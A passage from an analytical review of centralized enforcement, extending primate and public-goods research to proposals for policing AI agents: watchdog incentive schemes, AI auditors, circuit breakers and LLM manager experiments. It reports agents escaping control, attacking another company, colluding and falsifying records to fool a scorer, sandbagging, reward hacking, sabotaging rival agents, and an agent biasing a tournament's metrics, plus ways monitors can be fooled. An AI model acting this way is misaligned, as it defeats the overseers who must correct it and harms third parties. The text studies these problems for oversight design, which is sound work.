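Earnings also depend on whether the punisher knows who contributed. Leaders in the bribery game saw every contribution exactly. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that when information about contributions was unreliable, giving one player all the power to punish ended perverse punishment (punishment of contributors) but did not increase cooperation. A central punisher may therefore punish contributors less than peers would without deterring free riders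 any better.

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players move between groups with different kinds of punishment. Their theory predicted that players would choose a central authority unless contributions were very hard to observe. In the experiment, the success of central punishment depended both on how well players could observe contributions and on whether they needed protection from peers who punished contributors. A central punisher is likely to add less where peers already punish those who contribute little.

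### Short games and standing authorities

The leaders in the bribery game held office for one round at a time, and the Ugandan monitors for a single short game. A real authority may stay for years, which could increase or reduce corruption. Regular bribers would learn whom they can trust, and an official could reward them repeatedly. But an official who wants to keep the job might behave better, as the punishers who faced repeated elections did in Castillo and Hamman's experiment.

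Real authorities also have to find out who is breaking the rules. In the Ugandan cooperatives, 75 percent of the leaders Grossman surveyed said they tried to find out whether members were selling to middlemen, and more than half said members had reported others to them. More than 70 percent of members said such sales were forbidden and punishable, and over a quarter of those members said they had received a warning or punishment. A few leaders imposed the penalties, but they relied on many members for information. A group with a single punisher could therefore be unable to enforce its rules if members stopped reporting violations.

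Anonymity protected the leaders in the bribery game from revenge. A cooperative's leader has to keep living near any neighbour they fine, so they may be more reluctant to punish than an anonymous player. Members of a cooperative can also sell elsewhere or leave if they think the leader is unfair, which limits how far the leader can abuse the power to fine.

These experiments mostly compare groups that have a punisher with groups that don't. They were not designed to measure what happens when a group loses a punisher it has come to rely on, as happened to the macaques. Frank's model suggests that losing a punisher can be worse than never having one, because individuals may compete harder under policing and then do more damage when it stops. An experiment could test this by letting groups play ten rounds with a punisher, removing the punisher, and comparing their later contributions with those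 of groups that never had one.

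## Proposals for police agents among AI systems

A single designated punisher can raise contributions among people, and several researchers have proposed giving AI systems a similar job. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, suggests "policing agents" that would watch other AI systems in real time and step in when their behaviour crosses a set risk threshold. Campedelli admits the idea is provocative but points out that automated systems already stop malicious software faster than a person could.

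The proposals differ on who should do the policing. In some, a few appointed agents would act as watchdogs, judges or regulators, roughly as a few macaques policed their group. Another is nearly the reverse, with many agents restraining the strongest ones.

### A coalition against defectors

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better and its owners will make more copies of it. One defence is an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperating AI systems would band together, with human help, to stop any other system from exploiting them or seizing control. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a ruling power that people accept in exchange for protection.

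This idea is modeled on human groups. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people form "reverse dominance hierarchies", in which ordinary members of a group combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons make this easier, because a weak person with a pistol can defeat a strong one. The macaque evidence gives the Leviathan almost no support, because in that group the strongest animals policed the rest.

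Hendrycks lists several ways such policing could fail. It works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power may be as unequal among AI systems as wealth is among people. Weapons may not offset this inequality if advanced AI systems are hard to disable.

The coalition also needs most of its members to take part. Suppose one of ten AI systems holds 40 percent of the total power and the other nine share the rest equally. Together the nine can outmatch it, but if three of them stay out, the remaining six only equal it. Because confronting a powerful system is risky and the benefits go to everyone, each has a reason to stay out, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

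A coalition that can restrain a rogue AI could also turn against people. Hendrycks says that helping AI systems cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans, and that a Leviathan replaces the danger from one agent with the danger that the whole system fails. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AI systems with different goals may be less risky than a single powerful one.

Humans would have to remain part of the arrangement to prevent collusion, but they have little to offer advanced AI systems in return. Developers could build systems that need human wellbeing to function. Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce systems that get around this requirement, so it might work only temporarily.

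### Paying watchdogs to report

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose something closer to an ordinary police force. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and one kind of argument is that the AI systems have good reason to behave. In the proposed force, "watchdog" AI systems check "worker" systems. A watchdog earns a reward for convincingly showing that a worker or another watchdog attempted something unacceptable, such as copying itself off the company's servers, and receives a penalty for an invalid or unjustified report.

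The watchdogs' purpose is to raise P, the chance that an offender gets caught. An AI system that weighs its expected gains will behave if

U(default) > (1 − P) × U(success) + P × U(caught)

where U is the value the system places on each outcome. This is the same reasoning as for fines in a public goods game, with the addition that developers can also make good behaviour more rewarding.

Clymer and colleagues give an example of an AI system that cares only about its next reward, a number between 0 and 1. It gets 0.9 if nobody catches it misbehaving, somewhat more if it also completes its task, and 0 if it gets caught. Even if a successful offence brought the maximum of 1, it would be worthwhile only if P, the chance of getting caught, were below 0.1, so watchdogs that exposed more than one attempt in ten would be enough to deter the system.

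The threshold is that low only because success can't be worth more than 1. If a system valued success 100 times as much as behaving, and valued being caught at zero, the watchdogs would have to expose more than 99 percent of attempts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems might want things no developer could match, such as control over a large part of the world. The argument therefore depends on knowing what the systems want, which is hard to establish. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's maximum strength as moderate and warn that strongly superhuman systems might escape the incentives entirely.

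The watchdogs need the right incentives too. Suppose that, on the same scale, they get 0.9 for staying silent, 1 for a report that human evaluators uphold and 0 for one they reject. A watchdog then gains by reporting only if the chance of being upheld is above 90 percent, so the high default reward that keeps workers honest also discourages watchdogs from reporting. If a rejected report earned 0.6 instead, the threshold would fall to 75 percent, but the evaluators would have to deal with more false accusations.

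Clymer and colleagues name two main problems. The first is that humans must be able to check the accusations reliably, which gets harder as the workers' tasks become more difficult to understand. The second is that human evaluators may be vulnerable to threats. In the researchers' survey of thirty people, 17 percent said they would not report a misaligned AI system that threatened to make them suffer later.

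The second problem is that watchdogs and workers might coordinate. In the example, a worker has little to offer as a bribe, because a watchdog that can prove an offence already gets the maximum reward for reporting it. Staging offences would also leave the pair worse off overall, since the worker would lose 0.9 and the watchdog would gain only 0.1. But these calculations assume that each system cares only about its own reward. If a watchdog and a worker both want to escape human control, the watchdog may prefer to stay silent.

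The proposed remedies are to train the systems so that their goals are unlikely to match, and to organize them so that many would have to cooperate to do serious harm. Adding watchdogs helps only if they differ from one another. Suppose each of four watchdogs has a 50 percent chance of ignoring an offence. If their decisions are independent, all four will ignore it about 6 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, all four will ignore it 50 percent of the time, the same as a single watchdog.

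### Policing a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, could first emerge from many specialized agents trading skills, even if no single agent is especially capable. Testing each agent separately might miss this. They propose that the agents trade in markets with controlled connections to the outside world, protected by four layers of defence: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation.

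Enforcers have several jobs in this design:

- An AI overseer decides whether an agent acted maliciously or negligently. If so, the agent loses a deposit that it had to pay before taking on high-stakes work.
- An AI judge checks whether a finished task meets the terms of the contract, and the payment goes through only if it does.
- Circuit breakers slow or pause activity automatically when warning signs appear, such as a sudden jump in transactions.
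- Independent human overseers investigate incidents and can intervene.

An offender may have nothing left to pay a fine with, and requiring a deposit in advance solves this problem. The deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, has a 50 percent chance of getting caught and keeps the gain either way, the deposit must exceed $2,000. Agents also must not be able to abandon a bad record and return under a new name, so Tomašev and colleagues would give each one a permanent identity tied to a legal owner.

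The circuit breakers are the proposal most like the macaques' policing, because a pause stops a dangerous situation before anyone decides who is to blame, much as an impartial intervention ends a fight. But a pause also stops agents that did nothing wrong, which is presumably why the design starts with local measures, such as higher transaction costs, before pausing the whole market.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it. They therefore want some triggers to change and remain secret, as in a financial audit. Secret triggers can still deter agents if the agents know what is forbidden and only the method of detection is hidden. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the enforcer applied a threshold fairly.

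Tomašev and colleagues' main objection to their own proposal is the risk of capture. Powerful people or a group of agents could take control of the central infrastructure the market depends on, then disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. The enforcer might also take bribes, or the host might be dishonest from the start. Tomašev and colleagues call for ways to keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible", but this is a goal rather than a method. They also propose preventing any agent, owner or group from acquiring too much power. That would help stop one agent from outmatching the rest, but an enforcer needs power of its own, and the macaques that policed could do so with little effort or risk because they were so much more powerful than the others.

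Campedelli raises further objections that apply to any AI police. AI systems are often so opaque that it is hard to define which of their behaviours are abnormal or harmful. Operators could also abuse police agents as a means of surveillance. Criminologists have long studied what makes policing accountable, legitimate and proportionate, and Campedelli thinks designers of police agents should draw on this work.

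### A regulator that fines colluding firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built an enforcer and measured its effect in a simulated market. Two LLM agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. They could not communicate directly, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes between rounds.

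Firms in such a market can collude by dividing the products between them. The experiment follows an earlier study in which the price of a product was $100 minus half the number of units sold. Suppose each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that costs one firm $40 costs the other $50. If they compete, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, and buyers pay higher prices.

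The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms were told only to maximize profit. Under the second, their prompts also banned collusion and dividing the market. Under the third, a public regulator watched the market and imposed penalties.

The regulator was ordinary code with no language model. It looked for four signs of collusion: simultaneous changes in output, outputs that stayed unusually similar across firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specializing in one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend the firm for several rounds. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. Each round, both firms received a notice of their own status and their rival's.

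Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same condition for deterrence as in the public goods game. In the market example above, a 35 percent fine costs a colluding firm $630, so it deters collusion if the firm has to pay in at least 56 percent of the rounds in which it colludes. A 100 percent fine costs the firm $1,800 and deters collusion if the firm has to pay in at least 20 percent of those rounds.

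The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), according to how much more the firms divided the market than competing firms would.

| | No rules | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
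| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The regulator lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

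The threat of punishment alone was not enough to prevent collusion. The regulator acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. A typical run therefore included several fines, so the regulator mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. It suspended firms only 12 times and blocked another 244 suspensions because the collusion had not lasted long enough. This restraint was sensible, because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly, which the regulator was supposed to prevent.

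The experiment is good evidence that an enforcer can change how LLM agents behave where a written rule can't, but the reason is less clear. In its notices, the regulator also advised firms to diversify and told them how close they were to regaining good standing. A fourth set of runs with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed. The collusion score also relies on concentration and specialization, two of the signs the regulator penalized. Firms could have learned to avoid these signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognize that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

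The regulator was fixed code, so the firms could not persuade it to ignore an offence. Fixed code was enough only because the market was simple, with every quantity public and just two firms to watch. The researchers have not yet tested the regulator on three or more firms, or on firms that can talk to each other.

### Can a few monitors follow a large population?

Agents that do open-ended work leave long records of their reasoning and actions, which are much harder to check than quantities and prices. An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how long these records can be. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

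Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer that graded their tests.

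The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process). If the average were only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI had to raise the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

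METR (2026) describes these analysis agents as "often-unreliable". They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and the investigators had no safeguard in case the analysis agents deliberately deceived them. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents under investigation and that good ways to oversee AI "swarms" don't yet exist. The macaque enforcers, in contrast, were far more powerful than the animals they policed.

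The records were also imperfect. They missed a small part of the agents' communication, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This is still a problem for proposals that rely on AI judges, because the agents put considerable effort into fooling what they believed was an AI judge.

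The incident also casts doubt on the assumption that AI systems won't collude. The reward calculation for watchdogs assumes that each system protects its own reward, but some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents active in the group during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many of the agents that took such risks had little chance of passing anyway, and nobody had assigned them to police one another. But an enforcer would face the same problem, since a penalty can't deter an agent that has no reward left to lose.

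The investigators used AI to reconstruct events after they had happened, so the case provides little evidence about whether police agents could have stopped them. Semafor therefore went too far in concluding that the idea of using AI to counter rogue AI had "got a real-world test, and came up short." Real-time policing would probably be demanding, though, because more than 50 agents had joined the group within hours of its first message, and a monitor would have had to find them among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

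Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors more systematically. They used transcripts of AI agents at work that METR's human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour, including reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. When the auditors were set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. Auditors set to catch more misbehaviour also raised more false alarms.

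Whether this is good enough depends on how common the offence is and how the enforcer responds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 100 | 80 |
| Innocent | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 14 percent of the flagged transcripts contain real sandbagging, so if the enforcer fined every flagged agent, most of those it punished would be innocent. The fines could still deter offenders, because an offender would be 16 times as likely to be fined as an innocent agent. In the five-player public goods game, where free riding gains 5 points, an enforcer with these error rates would need a fine of about 7 points to deter free riding, compared with just over 5 for a perfect enforcer.

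On the same figures, Clymer and colleagues' watchdogs would ignore most of their own alarms unless they could find further evidence, because a report is worth making only if it has a 90 percent chance of being upheld. They would also miss 20 offences in 100, which is far too many if a single undetected offence could cause a catastrophe. Hall and Thompson similarly consider the auditors unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An overseer who knows the error rates can calculate the true figure of 100 from the 575 flags without knowing which flags are correct.

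Real catch rates could well be lower. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instructions from its recorded reasoning. An agent that expected an audit might hide its intentions better.

The macaque enforcers had none of these difficulties, because fights in their open compound were easy to see. An enforcer didn't need a record of what had led to a fight, and the fighters couldn't falsify what it saw. An enforcer among AI agents may have to read a lot of text before it knows anything is wrong, unless other agents report what they see.

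A company can run thousands of instances of one model as monitors, so the number of enforcers need not be small. But the instances would share the same weaknesses, so a deception that worked on one would probably work on many. They might also all refuse to monitor. When Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, both models refused to review the transcripts, though a different prompt might have changed that.

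## Groups of language-model agents with one manager who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one LLM agent in a group the power to punish. That agent also played the game and could gain or lose by it, much as the policing macaques lived in the group they policed. The regulator that fined colluding firms, by contrast, was ordinary code with no stake in the market.

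### How the game worked

Five agents played a 20-round public goods game in which each received 20 tokens per round and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Each contributed token returned 0.32 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.68 and the group's total rose by 0.6.

One agent, the manager, saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 3. The manager paid for both out of its own earnings and did not receive the fined tokens.

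By the earlier formula, an agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so a fine of 15 deters it if the fine is certain. The fine costs the manager 5 tokens, but if the agent then contributes everything, the manager gets 6.4 more tokens each round and recovers the cost in one round. This makes the second-order free-rider problem mild for the manager. However, the budget covers only two such fines a round, so the manager can't deter three or four complete free riders at once.

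The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, usually in groups of five copies of one model. They ran each of the main setups five times, and some of the others only twice. The manager could be permanent, change every round, or face an election every five rounds.

An agent counted as cooperating in a round if it contributed anything, whether 1 token or 20, so a lot of free riding is possible even with a high cooperation rate. With no manager and no messages, Claude agents cooperated 100 percent of the time but gave only 10 tokens on average, so their groups gained half of what they could have.

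### Was it the manager or the talking?

Without a manager, Grok agents contributed 16 percent of the time and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents always contributed, and Qwen agents contributed 56 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the type of manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement "rescues defectors".

However, agents in the groups with managers could also message one another, while those in the groups without managers could not. Another experiment let agents talk without a manager, so it is the fairer comparison for the groups with managers. The table gives cooperation rates without a manager and, in the last column, the average contribution when agents could talk.

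| Model | Silent, first experiment | Silent, second experiment | Talking | Tokens given when talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% | 5.7 |

Talking alone brought Grok to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent. Compared with talking alone, adding the manager changed the result by 5 points for Grok and by between −6 and 14 points for Qwen. So most of the improvement attributed to enforcement in the headline figures probably came from talking.

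The two silent columns describe the same conditions and should roughly agree, but the results for Gemini and DeepSeek each differ by 30 to 40 points from one column to the other. Qwen's results are similarly inconsistent under an elected manager. It cooperated at most 76 percent of the time in the experiment on managers, but between 88.5 and 96.5 percent in one that varied only what the agents were told about whether the other players were human. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation and advise caution about differences of a few percentage points. For some models, even a 30-point difference could be due to chance or the wording of the prompt.

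This instability also makes the ranking of managers less reliable. Seyedin and colleagues found that permanent managers worked best, followed by elected and then rotating ones. The other five models nearly always contributed under an elected manager, so the ranking probably depends mostly on Qwen. Groups with rotating managers also earned slightly more on average than groups with elected ones. The earnings figures are doubtful, though, because they don't match the rules of the game. Five agents that contribute everything for 20 rounds, with no fines or rewards, should gain 1,200 tokens on top of their endowments, but the paper reports 1,520 for such a group.

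Managers did not make Qwen more honest. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25 percent. By that measure, Qwen broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises in groups with a manager, compared with 20 percent in groups that could talk but had no manager. It kept breaking promises even though the manager could compare each contribution with what the agent had announced.

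In another test, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four agents running on another. Qwen agents cooperated 91 to 95 percent of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, much more than under a Qwen manager. This suggests that the manager mattered a good deal for Qwen agents, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on the workers and not on the manager. The managers in this test never fined or rewarded an agent. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as it often was for the powerful macaques, or the agents may have needed only one cooperative agent that talked to the others. Testing the same groups with a manager who has no powers would help to separate these explanations.

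### Mixed groups without a manager

The nearest counterpart to the macaque removals is a comparison of mixed groups with and without a manager. Each group had five agents, each running a different one of the six models. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. The same combinations then ran without a manager, but the agents could still talk, so the comparison separates the manager's effect from that of communication.

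| Group without a manager | Cooperation | Change from group with manager | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% | −0.5 points | 18.2 |
| All except Gemini | 90.0% | −9.0 | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | 86.5% | −12.5 | 12.9 |
| All except Grok | 85.5% | −13.5 | 17.1 |
| All except GPT-4o | 84.0% | −15.0 | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | 80.5% | −19.5 | 12.9 |
| Four Claude agents and one Qwen | 99.5% | Not tested | 19.5 |

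Cooperation lasted only in the mix without Qwen. In groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, the contributions of both fell towards zero by round 20, much as they do among people in repeated games without punishment. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing almost fully throughout. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two.

The number of free riders does not fully explain the reported results. The group without Grok also had only one habitual free rider, Qwen, yet the group lost 13.5 points. If the other four agents always contributed, Qwen contributed in only 27.5 percent of rounds. Four Claude agents contained Qwen's free riding, but four agents of different models could not.

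Each combination played only two games, or 200 decisions, so a single decision changes a result by half a percentage point. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one figure, because cooperation fell in all five mixes that contained Qwen.

The groups without a manager had never had one, whereas Flack compared the same animals on days with and without the males. The results therefore can't show how agents would behave after losing a manager they were used to, which Frank's model suggests could be worse than never having had one. The groups without a manager also had no elections or rewards, so fines may not explain the whole difference.

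### Paid, hidden and permanent managers

Three changes to the manager's role caused, or seemed to cause, problems. The first was paying the elected manager a salary of 5 tokens a round, which made private deal offers more common. Offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round) rose from 20 to 24 for Claude, from 12 to 26 for Qwen, and from 0 to between 1 and 7 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-4o made none with or without the salary. When the manager had to pay 3 tokens a round to hold the role, deal-making declined.

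Some of the examples that Seyedin and colleagues describe as corruption look harmless. In one "deal offer", Claude asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperated, which is an ordinary campaign promise. In another, Qwen offered to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent did the same. The researchers have not checked their categories against human judgment. Agents kept only 18 percent of the deals the researchers could trace. Pay clearly led to more bargaining, but there is less evidence that it made managers enforce the rules unfairly. Direct payments to the manager are a more obvious danger. Baltaji and Varshney point out that a leader's fines may fail when the leader can benefit privately from those it governs.

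The second change made punishment anonymous. Normally everyone saw whom the manager fined and why, but now the target saw only that it had lost tokens, and the others saw nothing. The rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0 percent for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok, while Qwen's stayed at about 21 percent. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increases to weaker accountability. But only the manager could punish, so a fined agent could guess who had fined it. A more likely cause is that the other agents no longer saw free riders being fined, which would weaken deterrence. The increases are also small. Five games contain 500 agent-rounds, so a rate of 2 percent means at most ten broken promises.

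The third problem was that agents rarely replaced a manager. Groups made up of a single model kept the first elected manager through all 27 elections. Mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48 elections, and all four changes were between Claude and Grok. Votes were usually spread over several candidates, so the incumbent could win without a majority. In a group of five, an incumbent that votes for itself can win with one other vote if the remaining three agents each choose someone different.

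Elections may still be able to remove bad managers. Most of these groups were cooperating almost all the time, so they had little reason to replace their manager. A better test would be to install a manager that free rides or fines contributors and see whether the group votes it out.

### Elected leaders who cannot punish

Leaders who have no power to punish can also help a group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents fish from a shared lake that holds at most 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. The game ends after six months, or sooner if fewer than about 5 tons are left. If the remaining fish double each month, eight agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 6.25 tons each, and the stock will recover fully.

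In groups with elections, four agents were candidates and the rest were voters. Prompts gave the candidates personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Each month the candidates proposed plans, and the voters elected a leader, whose plan guided the group. The leader also saw everyone's catch, reported on it and opened a discussion. Some plans promised penalties for overfishing, but the leader could not impose them.

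Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4 percent and survival time by 128.6 percent compared with groups without leaders. A plain average over the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instructions gives smaller gains of 43 and 58 percent. The effect varied widely. With elected leaders, the lake lasted 4.5 months instead of 1.9 for eight GPT-4o agents told to be honest, but 3.3 months instead of 3.4 for eight GPT-4.1 agents allowed to deceive.

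The leader's personality affected the results more than whether the leader was elected. With a permanent competitive leader, the lake's fish stock nearly always collapsed in the first month. In the honest GPT-4o groups, the total catch was 221 tons under a permanent leader who cared about both its own catch and the group's, compared with 179 tons under elected leaders. Elections seem useful mainly as protection against a bad leader, since competitive candidates often got no votes.

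Elections may not fully explain even this result. In each eight-agent group with elections, four agents were candidates, and many of the candidates were prompted to care about others. Groups without leaders had no such agents. Altruistic candidates in particular caught few fish, which preserved the stock whether or not they won. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates would show how much the vote itself contributed.

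Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of a leader with still less influence over the others' rewards. Teams of 10 to 80 agents tried to build a computer game, and one version of the prompt named an agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad under every version of the prompt. A title and the right to assign work may do little for cooperation on their own.

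### Leaders who can take more than others

Unequal power did serious damage in the experiments in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed permanently. Each round, an agent's payoff was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

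Borah compared a group of equals with three kinds of unequal group:

- A boss moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than $30.
- A king also moved last and could take everything that was left.
- A lying king had the same power and could first give the others a false figure for the size of the pool.

None of these leaders could fine anyone, and apart from the king's announcement the agents could not communicate.

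Across 11 models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average of 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a lying king. The overall average decline was 64.9 percent. Results for individual models are based on five games each, but the decline is large and appears in models from several companies.

Even a selfish king should wait until the last round to empty the pool. Suppose each of the three others takes $12, which leaves $84. If the king takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and its payoff is 23. If it takes all $84, its payoff is 28, but nobody gets anything in later rounds. It gains 5 once and loses 23 in every round it could still have played. GPT-4o kings did roughly what this suggests, typically taking about $15 a round until the final round and then about $75. GPT-4o-mini kings took about $73 in the first round, which ended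 the game.

These failures were not due to poor arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time on a separate test of the rules, but destroyed the pool when it played as king. The word "king" doesn't seem to be responsible either, because replacing it with a neutral label hardly changed the results for the two models Borah tested this way.

The pool lasted longer when the leader had less power. Across the six models in the main study, it lasted an average of 4.5 rounds with a king, 8.2 with a boss and about 11.5 among equals. The boss therefore still did harm, even though it could take no more than anyone else. Results varied by model. When the agents were GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash, the pool survived every game with a king. When they were GPT-5, it survived every game with a boss but none with a king.

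### Agents who settled a conflict by tournament

Agents can sometimes stop a fight without a leader. In the Anthropic study, three copies of the same model worked on one machine, each with instructions to rewrite one program in a different programming language. They did not know about one another at first, but soon treated each other as saboteurs. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access.

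Agents running Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, although some of these runs began with one agent locking out the others. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament between their versions of the program. In the one Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents gave up theirs.

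The tournament ended a destructive conflict, but it was not impartial, because a competitor had shaped the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite it as an example of agents building an institution. Rust programs usually run fast, so Rust might have won a fair contest too. Still, an impartial third party could have chosen the measures. An enforcer could do that job without the power to fine. The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for. In some other truces, the agents asked a human to decide.

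Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Seyedin and colleagues used the even older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have also overtaken the others they tested. Their results may therefore be weak evidence of how current models would behave as managers or workers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments differ most clearly in what the leader could do with its power. The manager in the public goods game could take tokens from others but could not keep them, and every fine reduced its own earnings. Borah's king could keep everything it took. Both leaders had more power than the other agents, but only the manager's power could serve the group without also giving the manager a direct way to exploit the group.

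Communication probably also matters. In Seyedin and colleagues' groups without a manager, talking raised average cooperation across six models from 59 to 92 percent. Faulkner and colleagues' agents discussed their catches every month, but Borah's agents could not make agreements or complain about the king, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from unequal power alone. Letting every agent punish might not have protected Borah's agents, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that peer punishment did not increase cooperation among LLM agents.

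The games also differ in how much harm one greedy move can do. In the public goods game, every agent gets another 20 tokens each round, regardless of what happened before. In a shared lake or pool, taking too much once can end the game for everyone. Competitive leaders in the fishing game and kings in Borah's game both had this effect, although the leaders had no formal right to take more than others. The measures widen the gap, because a single token counted as cooperation in one study, while a single collapse counted as failure in the other.

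An experiment could separate these causes by starting with Borah's king and changing one rule at a time, first letting the agents talk, then capping what the king can take, and finally letting it impose fines. The comparison between kings and bosses already covers the cap, and it supports letting an enforcer penalize others without giving it a larger claim on what the group shares.

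## When free riders can pay the enforcer

An enforcer that gets no extra share of the common pool can still profit from its position if the members it polices can pay it. Baltaji and Varshney studied this in 4,320 games among LLM agents, using a version of the human bribery game. Groups earned less when members could pay the enforcer, and making the payments public often increased the loss.

### How the game worked

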